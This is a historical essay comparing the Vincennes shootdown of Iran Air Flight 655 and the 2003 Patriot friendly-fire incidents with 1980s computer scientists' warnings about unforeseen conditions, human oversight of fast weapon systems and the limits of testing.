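# The Vincennes Shootdown and the Patriot Friendly-Fire Incidents as Tests of 1980s Warnings about Military Computing

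## The two weapon systems and the three shootings

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot and Aegis, the combat system on the *Vincennes*, both rely heavily on computers to find aircraft by radar, track them and work out how to hit them. The computers do this faster than any crew could by hand, and people make the few remaining decisions. People have argued ever since over whether the shootings show that computers should not do this work.

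The argument about computers and weapons was already some years old in 1988. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned in 1985 from a Pentagon advisory panel on computing for missile defence and published his reasons. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that researchers in Palo Alto had started in the early 1980s, made a similar case. Their main target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", rather than Aegis or Patriot. President Ronald Reagan had proposed it in March 1983 as a shield of sensors and weapons, many of them in space, that would destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. No other military project required software to do so much. The programs would have had to run a battle of perhaps half an hour against an attack that nobody had ever seen, and a failure could have led to the destruction of whole cities. But the critics' warnings were general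 enough to cover smaller weapons already in service. They warned that conditions would arise that nobody had foreseen, that people are a weak check on the machine, and that tests cannot stand in for war.

### From radar echo to missile

Every air-defence system goes through the same steps. First, its radar detects something, which means only that a pulse has come back. The computer then links successive echoes into a track, its record of one object, with a number, position, course, speed and usually an altitude. The next step, classification, is deciding whether the object is an aircraft, a ballistic missile or a cruise missile. Identification, which follows, is deciding whose it is. A person or the computer then decides whether to shoot, within the rules of engagement, the orders governing when a force may open fire. Finally, the system launches a missile and guides it to the target.

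Radar is very good at the first two steps but much less helpful with the next two. It measures where an object is and how it moves, and a crew or a program has to infer from that what the object is. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the radar operators on the *Vincennes* could not tell a large aircraft from a small one at any angle, so an Airbus carrying 290 people and a two-seat fighter looked alike on their screens.

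### Identification friend or foe

The usual way round this is to ask the aircraft. Identification friend or foe, or IFF, is a radio query from a ship, a battery or another aircraft, to which a transponder on board replies with a code. Civilian air traffic control uses the same method. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British summary of the Tornado inquiry, lists five modes, which can work alone or in parallel. Four of them matter here. Modes 1 and 2 are military. Mode 3 is the one that airliners use, though military aircraft can send it too, and a variant of it reports the aircraft's altitude. Mode 4 is military and encrypted, so an enemy cannot easily fake it. (American documents usually write the numbers in Roman numerals.)

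A correct Mode 4 reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query is good evidence of a friend, but no reply means "foe". Silence may come from an enemy, from a friend whose transponder has failed, or from a friend queried by a battery that doesn't have the right codes loaded. In the Gulf in 1988, the replies were also ambiguous. The US Department of Defense recorded that Iranian military aircraft had been sending Modes 1, 2 and 3 and sometimes flew along commercial air routes, while airliners changed their modes and codes as they crossed the Gulf. On 18 April 1988, during an earlier clash with American ships, Iranian F-4 fighters had sent nothing.

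An IFF reply also has to be matched to the right aircraft. The Aegis computer did this automatically for the replies it stored with each track. But the *Vincennes* also had a separate IFF panel, which showed the identification supervisor replies from whatever stretch of range he had selected. The selection did not follow a moving aircraft, so he had to shift it by hand.

### Aegis

The Navy built Aegis for the open ocean, to deal with many attackers at once. Its SPY-1 radar fed one set of computers that kept the tracks and another that controlled the weapons. The crew ran the system from the combat information centre, a darkened room full of consoles. An operator who selected, or "hooked", a track got a small readout of its course, speed, altitude and IFF replies. The captain and his senior officers faced four large screens, each 42 inches square, that showed the position, course and speed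 of every track with symbols on a map. The screens could not show altitude as it changed, so anyone who wanted to know whether an aircraft was climbing had to look at a small readout or ask.

People were involved early in the process. On 3 July 1988, a console operator gave the airliner's track its first label, "unknown-assumed enemy", as it crossed from the Iranian coast to the sea. The identification supervisor queried its transponder. A tactical information coordinator passed reports over an internal voice circuit, and an anti-air warfare coordinator directed the air battle from his own console. A more senior air-warfare officer sat beside the captain and gave him an overall assessment. To fire, the missile supervisor asked the anti-air warfare coordinator to confirm the engagement order by voice and pressed a button marked for the purpose, and the captain turned a key.

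Aegis tracked targets and aimed the missiles, while the crew identified the targets. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed in his endorsement of the investigation that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to recognise types of aircraft, and that people still had to make that judgment. This fairly describes the equipment, but it doesn't settle how well the equipment helped the crew judge. Crowe himself recommended more work on the displays.

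### Patriot

The Patriot missile system travels on trucks. *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a typical battery as a radar, a control station, a generator, radio masts and six to eight launchers, with about 90 soldiers. The single radar searches for targets, tracks them and guides the missiles, but covers a limited sector of sky. Only the control station has people in it during an engagement, and it seats two to four. A tactical control officer approves targets and checks the rules of engagement, an assistant sends the launch command, and a third soldier keeps contact with headquarters and the other batteries. Above them, a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority controls who may fire at what.

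Patriot's software does more than Aegis did on the *Vincennes*. It compares each track with stored criteria, such as the shape of its flight path and whether it answers IFF, and displays a symbol showing how it has classified the track. The possible classifications include an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions and therefore threatens the battery directly, and a tactical ballistic missile, the short-range kind that Iraq had. The crew in the truck starts from the computer's classification and considers whether there is reason to doubt it. A wrong identity could therefore start in the program, whereas on the *Vincennes* it had to go through a person before it became the ship's identification of the target.

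After classifying a target, Patriot acts according to which of two modes it is switched to. John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the system on and off since the late 1970s, describes both in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode the crew can abort a missile in flight. CSIS writes that only the final launch decision requires a person, which is true of semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode even that decision does not require a person if a launcher is ready. Crews can also put the launchers on standby, which prevents the system from firing in automatic mode until someone returns a launcher to ready.

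An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. At that height the computer had little else to confuse with a warhead, and in a nuclear war the Army would have accepted a great deal of risk. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft of every kind. When the Army first fielded it in January 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode. From 1988, upgrades gave Patriot a limited ability to hit ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle each step. Crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army kept the practice. By 2003 Patriot's operation was "largely automatic", according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon.

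### Iran Air Flight 655

In the summer of 1988 Iran and Iraq were in the eighth year of their war, and both had been attacking ships in the Gulf. The US Navy was there to protect some of the tankers. On the morning of 3 July the *Vincennes* and a frigate, the *Elmer Montgomery*, were exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus A300 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. It was leaving 27 minutes late for Dubai, about half an hour away. Accounts differ on the takeoff time only because they use different clocks. The US Department of Defense gives 06:47 Greenwich time and 10:17 Iranian time. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a short history by the director of the Navy's historical office, gives 09:47, which fits the ship's clock.

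The cruiser's radar picked up the aircraft almost at once, 47 nautical miles away. Within about three minutes, people in the combat information centre were calling it an F-14, a type of fighter that the United States had sold to Iran before the 1979 revolution and that Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. The ship sent radio warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies and got no answer. Captain William Rogers had at first told his superior that he would engage at 20 miles, but he waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away before firing. Two missiles hit it about eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet.

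How long Rogers had to decide depends on where the count begins. The US Department of Defense counted seven minutes and eight seconds from first detection to impact. Rogers first heard that the aircraft might be a threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided, and the gunboats took up most of his attention in between. General George Crist, whose command covered the Gulf, said Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, counting from when the aircraft came within ten miles. The investigators had no passenger list and wrote that some 290 people from six nations had died. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported 290 that August, and the number has not changed since. The Navy's inquiry came to centre on how the ship's computer records of the flight compared with what the crew reported.

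### The Tornado, the F/A-18 and the F-16

Patriot's job in Iraq in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board noted that it had no assigned role against aircraft, though batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The deployment included up to 40 American fire units and 22 from allied countries, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties overhead. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the board concluded that it definitely stopped eight and probably stopped the ninth. It also engaged two friendly aircraft. Hawley counts eleven engagements in all, two of them fratricides, the military's term for mistaken attacks on one's own side.

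In the first Patriot shooting, a missile struck a Tornado at nearly 18,000 feet, just after it began its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. It was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait and 23:48 on 22 March in Greenwich, which is why official papers give the earlier date. The battery's screen had shown an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery, and an IFF query had brought no response. According to the Ministry of Defence, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the American investigation found the battery had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules of engagement.

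On 2 April a Patriot missile hit a single-seat F/A-18C near Karbala, about 50 miles south of Baghdad, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, 30. He was on a bombing run at the time according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*, but returning from a mission according to UPI (2003). UPI also reported that he had named Patriot missiles among his chief worries in his last e-mail home. This time the system had falsely indicated a ballistic missile, and Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. It is less clear than in the Tornado shooting how long the soldiers had, but according to Hawley, ballistic missile engagements often happen too fast for a battery to ask the Air Force for permission. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the military took more than 20 months to release its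 findings, which concerned the operators at two batteries.

Between these two shootings, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf after its radar locked on to his plane. He used an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon the Patriot crew in Kuwait thought they were facing. The Defense Science Board counts this as the third fratricide incident of the war involving Patriot and says the battery was mistaken for an enemy one. The missile disabled the radar but hurt nobody because the radar stood some way from the rest of the battery, as an American official explained in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003).

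The incident almost certainly happened on Monday, 24 March. In Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, both that official and US Central Command put it on the Monday, and a *Washington Post* report quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003) places it a day after the loss of the Tornado. Some accounts give 25 March, probably because Central Command announced the incident on the Tuesday.

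## What computer scientists warned of in the 1980s

Most of the warnings come from five texts, and the earliest was about conventional weapons as much as nuclear ones. In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon office that paid for much of American computer science, issued a five-year, $600 million plan called Strategic Computing. It promised the Army a vehicle that could find its own way, the Air Force an automated assistant for pilots, and the Navy a "battle management system" that would forecast events and suggest responses. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman (1984) replied in *Strategic Computing* on behalf of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). They objected above all to the plan's reliance on artificial intelligence, which then often meant programs built from rules supplied by human experts. They argued that nobody should use such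 programs for decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

Two more texts date from the summer of 1985. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays that Parnas submitted with his resignation on 28 June. The New York Times (1985) reported that he had helped develop the battle computer program for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft and still advised the Navy. On the day he resigned, a congress of physicians against nuclear war opened in Budapest. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for that congress, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that proving a weapon's program correct could not rule out a catastrophic accident. Smith was a researcher at Xerox and one of the CPSR assessment's three authors.

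Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, reviewed the record of false alarms and other computer failures. In the same year, David Bellin and Gary Chapman edited *Computers in Battle*, a collection that one contributor, Jacky (1989), recommended as the most comprehensive review of the subject. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky describes his own chapter as a history of the Strategic Computing program and the dispute over it, so the chapter is more relevant to DARPA's politics than to how weapons fail.

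These people were in close touch. Borning adopted Smith's terms and thanked Parnas for his help, so their agreement is better read as one school's view than as several independent findings.

### The warning about unforeseen conditions

Smith begins with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which the designers had not considered. According to Borning, the warning system gave the attack a certainty of 99.9%. The officers who conferred disbelieved the warning, partly because the system was new and partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York.

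In Smith's view the program had not failed on its own terms. He and the other critics explained such cases with an argument that has four premises:

1. A program acts on a model, a description of the few features of the world that its designers thought relevant. The model behind some traffic lights, for example, includes vehicles with enough metal to trigger a detector under the road.
2. Designers have to leave most things out of the model, or they would never finish. Bicycles contain too little metal, so cyclists wait at red.
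3. In war, some of what they left out will matter. Parnas pointed out that nobody can write the part of a program that recognises targets without assuming things about the enemy's equipment, and the enemy may change it on the day of the battle.
4. The program gives no sign that this has happened. As Ornstein and colleagues explain, it sorts whatever it meets into the categories it has. At Thule these did not include the moon, so the program reported missiles.

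Many computer scientists hoped to prevent failures by proving programs correct. Smith uses a toy example to show why this would not have helped at Thule. Suppose a specification reads: given a number C, produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, types in 14 and gets back 1 and 14. The proof is sound, because 1 × 14 is 14, but the programmer forgot to say that neither factor may be 1. After he adds that, he may get −1 and −14. Such a proof shows only that the program agrees with the specification, and people wrote both. It doesn't check either against the world, so Smith wanted his colleagues to call it a proof of "relative consistency". In 1985 they could prove programs of only up to a few hundred lines, but his objection applies to programs of any length.

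Parnas came to a similar conclusion from engineering practice. Continuous functions mostly describe bridges and amplifiers, so a slightly larger input gives a slightly different output, and an engineer who knows the normal operating range can rule out surprises within it. Software lacks this continuity, so a tiny difference in input can send a program down another path, and a large program has too many possible states to test them all. Computer hardware is easier to check because it consists of many copies of small circuits, but programs seldom have this repetition.

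Hardly anyone would dispute that programs rest on incomplete descriptions, but none of these writers estimates how often the gaps cause serious harm. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, later came closer when she wrote that "virtually all" accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. The blogger egdaylight quotes her column alongside Smith's argument.

Smith ends by saying that there will always be another moonrise. No evidence could count against the warning in that form, so a usable test has to be stricter. Investigators would confirm the warning if they found that a weapon's hardware had worked and its program had followed the specification, but that the specification was wrong about something the designers had never considered. The warning would look weaker if a weapon served for years in varied fighting and its failures came from broken parts, coding errors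 or careless operators. It would also look weaker if the designers had known of the danger and left it in, because the failure would not then come from a lack of foresight.

Some well-known failures are weak tests of this warning. In June 1980 a chip failed in a computer at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The computer constantly sent out test messages in the same form as attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the faulty chip replaced the zeros with random digits. The cause was a broken part in a badly designed system that lacked the usual error checks, rather than an unfamiliar event in the outside world. An accident in which people misread correct data from the computer would not test the computer scientists' warning either.

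### The warning about the human check

Parnas wrote least about human operators, and his essays do not discuss one who doubts the computer and overrules it. He listed "little possibility of human intervention" among the properties of the missile shield, but he was thinking mainly of programmers. He explained that military software becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field. Helicopters had carried them to Navy ships, and in Vietnam they had left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that housed the computers. In a nuclear war, nobody would have time for such repairs.

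That worry came more from the debate about launch on warning, a policy of firing nuclear missiles as soon as sensors report an attack. Schaefer (1981), in *'Launch On Warning'*, a campaigner's article, called the president's veto under such a policy "nearly useless", since he would have no time to make an informed decision. The shield would have left even less time. Borning estimated that it would have about 90 seconds from the detection of a launch to hit missiles while their engines were still burning. Smith did not think that putting a person in charge would help at such speeds. He wrote that anyone uneasy about a computer deciding within seconds to annihilate Europe should be just as uneasy about a person doing so, because both rely on partial models.

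But a person needs more than time. When the NORAD chip failed on 3 June 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles launched from submarines and then more, and bomber crews started their engines. Duty officers at three command posts conferred, and the alert ended after three minutes and 12 seconds. They doubted the attack because NORAD had no sign of one, the posts were receiving different information, and the numbers followed no logical pattern. Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes* had only slightly longer, but the officers in 1980 had the advantage of a second source of information that did not pass through the faulty machine.

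Borning feared that such advantages were disappearing. Defence engineers wanted computers to merge data from many sensors into a single picture, because people could no longer do it by hand. With more data and shorter deadlines, people would have less time to check the result, and the computer would typically not show that it had exceeded its limits. He also expected officers to be less ready to blame a computer error during a crisis or a conventional war. His argument is that people need time, independent information and a willingness to doubt to catch a computer's mistake, and that fast weapons, merged data and international tension take these away.

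Smith saw a dilemma for designers. If they let people intervene, they can't be confident of how the whole system will behave, but if they don't, nobody can stop its mistakes. His example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, where operators made an equipment failure worse. The sociologist Charles Perrow treated it as a "normal accident". Ornstein and colleagues used the same example and wrote that a person and a machine that each do well alone often do quite poorly together.

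None of these authors describes an operator who believes the computer because it is usually right. Borning comes nearest, but his officers are swayed by the state of the world rather than the machine's good record. The plainest example of trust in machines in these texts comes from DARPA's director, Robert Cooper. At a Senate hearing in 1984, Joseph Biden began to ask what would happen if the president made a mistake, and Cooper interrupted to say that the technology might make such a mistake impossible.

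The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, of University College London, published "Ironies of Automation" in 1983, with industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in mind. She argued that designers automate a job because they think people do it badly, then leave people to watch the machine and do the parts the designers could not automate. But people cannot keep their attention for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Those who rarely do the job by hand lose the skill, and they have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. And if the computer decides faster than a person can, from more data, the person can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

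The computer scientists seem not to have used Bainbridge's paper. Parnas lists no references, and the notes to Smith's paper and the CPSR assessment are mainly about false alarms, program verification and defence policy. Borning's bibliography has well over a hundred entries, but Bainbridge is not among them. She and the computer scientists agree that people often lack the time to check a fast computer, and their agreement is stronger evidence because they seem to have reached it independently. If investigators found that a crew had trusted its computer too readily, however, that would support Bainbridge more than Parnas.

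An incident confirms the warning about the human check only if the computer produces a wrong output and a person with the authority to stop it lets it through for lack of time, information or doubt. Incidents in which people catch such errors count against the warning, and the critics' best-known cases are of this kind. In November 1979 a test tape with a simulated attack got into NORAD's live system. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to call President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. Borning concedes that human judgment was essential in 1979 and 1980, and that the United States was nowhere near launching its missiles. Ornstein and colleagues call people the "primary insurance" against such accidents.

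The critics could fairly answer that these alarms came in peacetime. The check at Thule was also slow. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* gives 15 to 20 minutes for it, and by Borning's figures a radar in Greenland would have detected real missiles only about 15 minutes before they landed. The critics thought people were a good check, but only when they had time and calm. People may also deserve less of the credit. A safety engineer writing in the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* attributes the absence of any loss from false alarms mostly to very conservative engineering.

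An incident is too weak a test of the warnings if the system fired on its own before anyone could object, because there was no human check that could have failed. It is also too weak if the computer was right and the people were wrong.

### The warning about testing

According to Parnas, programmers get software right by trial and error. Nobody expects a large program to work the first time, and companies release it once testers are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy managers. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software requires tests on the ground and then in flight, under conditions close to battle, and faults still turn up in combat. Nobody could stage a nuclear attack to test the missile shield, so it would have first faced realistic conditions in an actual war. Parnas concluded that no knowledgeable person would have much faith in it.

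The CPSR paper argued that simulation would not solve the problem, because designers build a simulator from the same understanding of the problem as the weapon. If they forget to account for the moon in the program, they will probably forget it in the simulation too. In Smith's terms, a simulation can show whether the program fits the model, but not whether the model fits the world.

Borning found that even years of ordinary use may not expose every fault in a system. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, had run for several years when an unusual hardware fault brought down the whole network in October 1980. Corrections can also introduce new errors, and Borning quotes an estimate that 20% to 50% of them do. A change meant to fix a timing fault in the space shuttle's software left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would fail to synchronise when the crew switched them on, and this delayed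 the first launch. A good test result is therefore only a partial guide to the next version of a program. The people in the American missile warning system also had incomplete practice, since the Missile Attack Conference, its highest level of consultation, had never met.

A fault would bear out the warning if it did harm in war and no practicable trial could have revealed it, for example because it appeared only when a real enemy, allied aircraft, civilians and frightened crews were all present. If a trial had revealed the fault beforehand, that would count against the warning, because it would mean that tests can predict failure in war and that somebody ignored them or sent the weapon out too soon. Cases where engineers could have run a realistic test but didn't are too weak to confirm the warning, because they show haste or cost-cutting and leave open what the test would have found.

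The Pentagon-commissioned Eastport Study Group thought the shield's software was feasible, though in 1985 it called software the project's paramount problem. It proposed making the software manageable by letting battle stations work largely on their own instead of under tight central coordination. Borning answered that each station would then have to do everything the whole system was meant to do, and that the stations would still affect one another. For instance, the noise when one station destroyed a warhead could disturb another's sensors. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft reply to Parnas and CPSR, that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. Smith could have accepted this, since his complaint was about the specification.

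### From a nuclear shield to a ship or a missile battery

Parnas wrote that he had not objected to defence work in the past, and that his conclusions rested on characteristics peculiar to the missile shield. Anyone who applies those conclusions to Aegis or Patriot has to show that the same characteristics matter there.

These warnings arguably apply to conventional air defence too. Nothing in Smith's account of models depends on nuclear missiles, and he illustrates it with traffic lights and refrigerators. Air-defence crews work under time pressure, as those on the *Vincennes* and in Kuwait did, and their enemies can change weapons and tactics without notice. No one can fully rehearse a gunfight at sea with airliners overhead, or an invasion with allied aircraft constantly above the Patriot units. Ornstein and colleagues were writing about vehicles, cockpits and naval command posts from the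 start, and they thought the limits they described applied to all computer systems.

The argument is weakest on testing. Parnas contrasted the shield with aircraft software, which pilots can try out in conditions close to battle, and a cruiser or a Patriot battery is much more like an aircraft. Crews can track real aircraft every day and fire at target drones, and engineers can correct the programs between wars. Parnas did say that faults still turn up in combat after such tests, but that is a much weaker claim than saying the weapon can't be tested realistically at all.

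A nuclear shield and an air-defence missile also have to meet different standards. The shield would have had one chance to work, and each warhead it missed could have destroyed a city. An air-defence missile can fail occasionally and still be worth having, so one bad engagement is weaker evidence against it than one leaked warhead would have been against the shield. Patriot's failures in 2003 were more than occasional, however, since two of its eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft.

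Smith also thought some subjects were much easier to model than others. He listed the flight paths of aircraft coming into airports among the easier ones, because the objects and their relations are regular and well defined. People's intentions are much harder to model. The crew of the *Vincennes* faced both problems at once, since Flight 655 was a scheduled flight and they had to judge whether its pilot meant to attack.

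The warning about the human check concerns cases where a computer is wrong and a person might have corrected it. The Patriot shootings fit this description, but on the *Vincennes* the crew itself misidentified the aircraft, so a critic who cites that case first has to show how the ship's Aegis system contributed to the mistake.

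## How critics read the shootings

Four days after the *Vincennes* fired, newspapers were quoting critics who felt vindicated. Nobody outside the Navy had yet seen the ship's computer recordings, and the Pentagon did not release its inquiry until August. Commentary from July 1988 is therefore poor evidence of why the ship fired, though it is a good record of what the writers believed and expected of computerised weapons. The same is true of much of the commentary on Patriot in April 2003. The critics also disagreed about what had gone wrong, and Parnas, who had a better claim than most to have warned of it, declined to judge the software.

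### The first week

The earliest claim that the Vincennes shootdown confirmed critics' warnings came from people who had little to do with computer science. *Beyond Visual Range*, published in the Los Angeles Times on 7 July, said the shooting had "fulfilled the worst fears of critics" who thought the Pentagon was wasting billions on exotic weapons. It quoted John Boyd, a retired Air Force weapons designer who had championed the F-16; Tom Amlie, an Air Force analyst; and Denny Smith, a congressman from Oregon who had been an Air Force pilot during the Vietnam War. All three objected to weapons that hit targets the shooter can't see.

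Critics argued that missiles could reach much farther than anyone could reliably identify an aircraft. The American IFF equipment then in use, the Mark 12, dated from the mid-1950s, and parts of it still ran on vacuum tubes. Its replacement was far behind schedule. During the Vietnam War, after American forces shot down at least one of their own jets, the Pentagon made pilots identify targets by eye. Smith thought visual identification was still the only certain method, and he predicted that the Air Force would return to it the first time a long-range missile killed Americans.

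Admiral Thomas Moorer, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended these weapons but, like their critics, expected friendly fire. Asked about American forces shooting down their own planes in a European war, he replied, "You can make a flat statement that that is going to happen." He thought waiting for a clear view of an aircraft was worse, because it can launch an Exocet missile at a ship before anyone on board can see it. He and the critics disagreed about whether the protection was worth the mistakes. The Patriot shootings later confirmed that such mistakes would happen, but they could not settle that disagreement.

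None of the reformers' argument depended on software. Even a perfect program would have had the same trouble telling an airliner from a fighter with the same radar data and IFF replies. One of the newspaper's military sources also correctly described Aegis as automatic in everything except identification, which people did. The reformers' case is closer to the later explanations that blame identification equipment than to anything Parnas or Smith wrote.

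Computer scientists argued about the shooting in the RISKS Digest (1988), an e-mail forum on the dangers of computers that Peter Neumann moderated for the Association for Computing Machinery. Parnas wrote in because the *San Francisco Chronicle* had misquoted him. He had told its reporter that it was ludicrous for people who couldn't tell an American F-14 from a French Airbus to claim that they could write software to tell Soviet warheads from decoys. But he had also said that nobody should expect a system built mainly to stop low, fast missiles to distinguish kinds of aircraft. He thought the crew had made an error if they took the word "threat" on a display to mean that the computer knew it was tracking a military aircraft. He added that there was "far too little information" to judge, and that the Aegis software might not have been involved.

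The joke is hard to reconcile with the caution. The joke's argument is that if the armed forces can't tell airliners from fighters, they are unlikely to manage the harder task of telling warheads from balloons. This works only if a machine built for the easier task had failed at it, and Parnas himself doubted that anyone had built Aegis for that task.

Gary Chapman, the executive director of CPSR and co-editor of *Computers in Battle*, replied in the same issue to readers who wanted the forum to leave out politics. He did not say what caused the shooting. He argued that a weapon's risk depends on both the machine and its setting. In his view, the missile shield would be almost harmless if it never had to deal with hostile warheads, and the reliability of a ship's radar matters so much because the ship is in a combat zone. He compared an engineer who questions such a deployment to a match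 manufacturer who warns customers not to strike matches near gasoline.

Chapman took a broader position than Parnas, who wrote in 1985 that his conclusions did not rest on political or policy judgments. In Chapman's view, the shooting could count as a failure of technology policy even if every part of Aegis had worked. This claim differs from the warning about unforeseen conditions, because the Navy knew that airliners crossed the Gulf.

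Other contributors were less restrained. Clifford Johnson wondered whether to call Captain Rogers's decision a "computer-prompted reflex". Henry Spencer replied that mistaken shootings are normal in war, and that anyone who boarded the flight as if in peacetime was "misinformed or crazy". Chaz Heritage asked where the Aegis data tape was, a question that proved useful. Neumann wrote at the end of the issue that he had received many more messages than he could print, "despite the lack of hard facts -- or perhaps precisely because of that lack".

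### The first victims of "artificial intelligence"

On 11 July the *Washington Post* published an account that supported the critics' case much better, and Neumann copied a long extract into that day's RISKS Digest. Military officials who were receiving briefings on the disaster had told the newspaper that the ship's computers could not handle the ambiguities of the flight. They said the computers had wrongly deduced that the aircraft was hostile and recommended the wrong action, and Rogers had believed them. The *Post* wrote that, if this was true, the dead might be the first known victims of "artificial intelligence", which it defined as letting machines go beyond monitoring to make deductions and recommendations.

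The Navy's inquiry later established that Aegis had displayed correct data, so this account was false. It was the version of events that best supported the warnings, and it fit those about unforeseen conditions and the human check almost perfectly. There were reasons to doubt it even before the inquiry, because the officials were anonymous and the extract contained conflicting reports. Officers described the airliner as descending, but the *Post* also cited a London newspaper's report that British eavesdroppers had found it was climbing.

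Herb Lin, who moderated a forum on arms control, thought the whole debate "sadly misdirected". He argued that the armed forces had known for 20 years that identification was a very hard problem. Ships sent into a crowded war zone would sooner or later destroy something innocent, and whatever caused this accident, something else would cause the next. He concluded that what mattered was the policy, not the technology. Like Smith's remark that there will always be another moonrise, his argument is hard to refute because it predicts no particular cause. It also makes the inquiry into the ship's computers almost pointless, which is a serious drawback if better displays or drills could have prevented this accident.

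The *Post*'s phrase started a separate argument among people who worked on artificial intelligence. Ken Lee posted the story to their forum under the heading "does AI kill?" and asked whether AI was useful for real applications, whether engineers could make it reliable, and whether anyone should use it where lives were at stake. The AIList Digest (1988) of 18 July collects the replies. A contributor named Morgan, at the University of Illinois, called the questions frivolous because nothing in the article showed that AI was involved, and because the captain was responsible for firing. Ted Jardine, at Boeing, found it "patently ridiculous" to say that Aegis had an AI component. Bill O'Farrell, at Syracuse University, guessed that the system might simply match radar characteristics and transponder signals to the words "friend" or "foe". If so, he wrote, the Iranians were perhaps the first victims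 of "table look-up". He also suspected that officials might have their own motives for blaming a machine.

These experts doubted the AI label, but most of them still accepted the *Post*'s account. Tom Holroyd blamed the captain and his superiors for using Aegis where airliners were flying, yet he assumed that a program had "incorrectly identified the airliner as hostile". James King, of the computer company NCR, thought the system had given the commander a wrong interpretation and recommendation, though a person had still made the decision. Whether the program counted as AI was a question of definition, and it matters much less for the 1980s warnings than whether the program misidentified the airliner. The forum's only evidence of a misidentification was the newspaper's report.

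Some replies bear on the warning about the human check. John Ockerbloom, at Yale, said that in an emergency he would have no time to find out how a program had reached its conclusion, so he would trust his own judgment if he had experience. Jardine thought a properly built AI system would have shown that its conclusion was tentative. Morgan, who had dismissed Lee's questions and rejected the link to AI, still allowed that one might read the story as a good argument against schemes, like Reagan's for missile defence, that remove human judgment.

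In August critics turned to how people had used the system. Jacob Cybulski wrote that AI companies forget that their product is just software and needs ordinary engineering. Wayne Mesard, of the research firm BBN, replied in the AIList Digest of 16 August that customers also need to know a system's limits, and that the Navy had expected Aegis "to perform beyond specifications". He compared this to the space shuttle *Challenger*, arguing that its booster joints had performed to specification when managers launched in conditions the joints were not designed for. This is close to Smith's complaint about specifications, but Mesard blames managers who use a machine outside its documented limits.

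Johnson had asked in July what odds of hostility would entitle a captain to fire. In August, a RISKS Digest contributor listed as "CFEEHRER" replied with a specific account of how a crew might have misjudged the evidence. A captain first has to discount each report for the unreliability of its source, he wrote, and few people do this well by intuition. In his example, a piece of evidence is nine times as likely to come from an attacker as from a harmless aircraft, but if the source is right only nine times in ten, that ratio falls to about 4.3.

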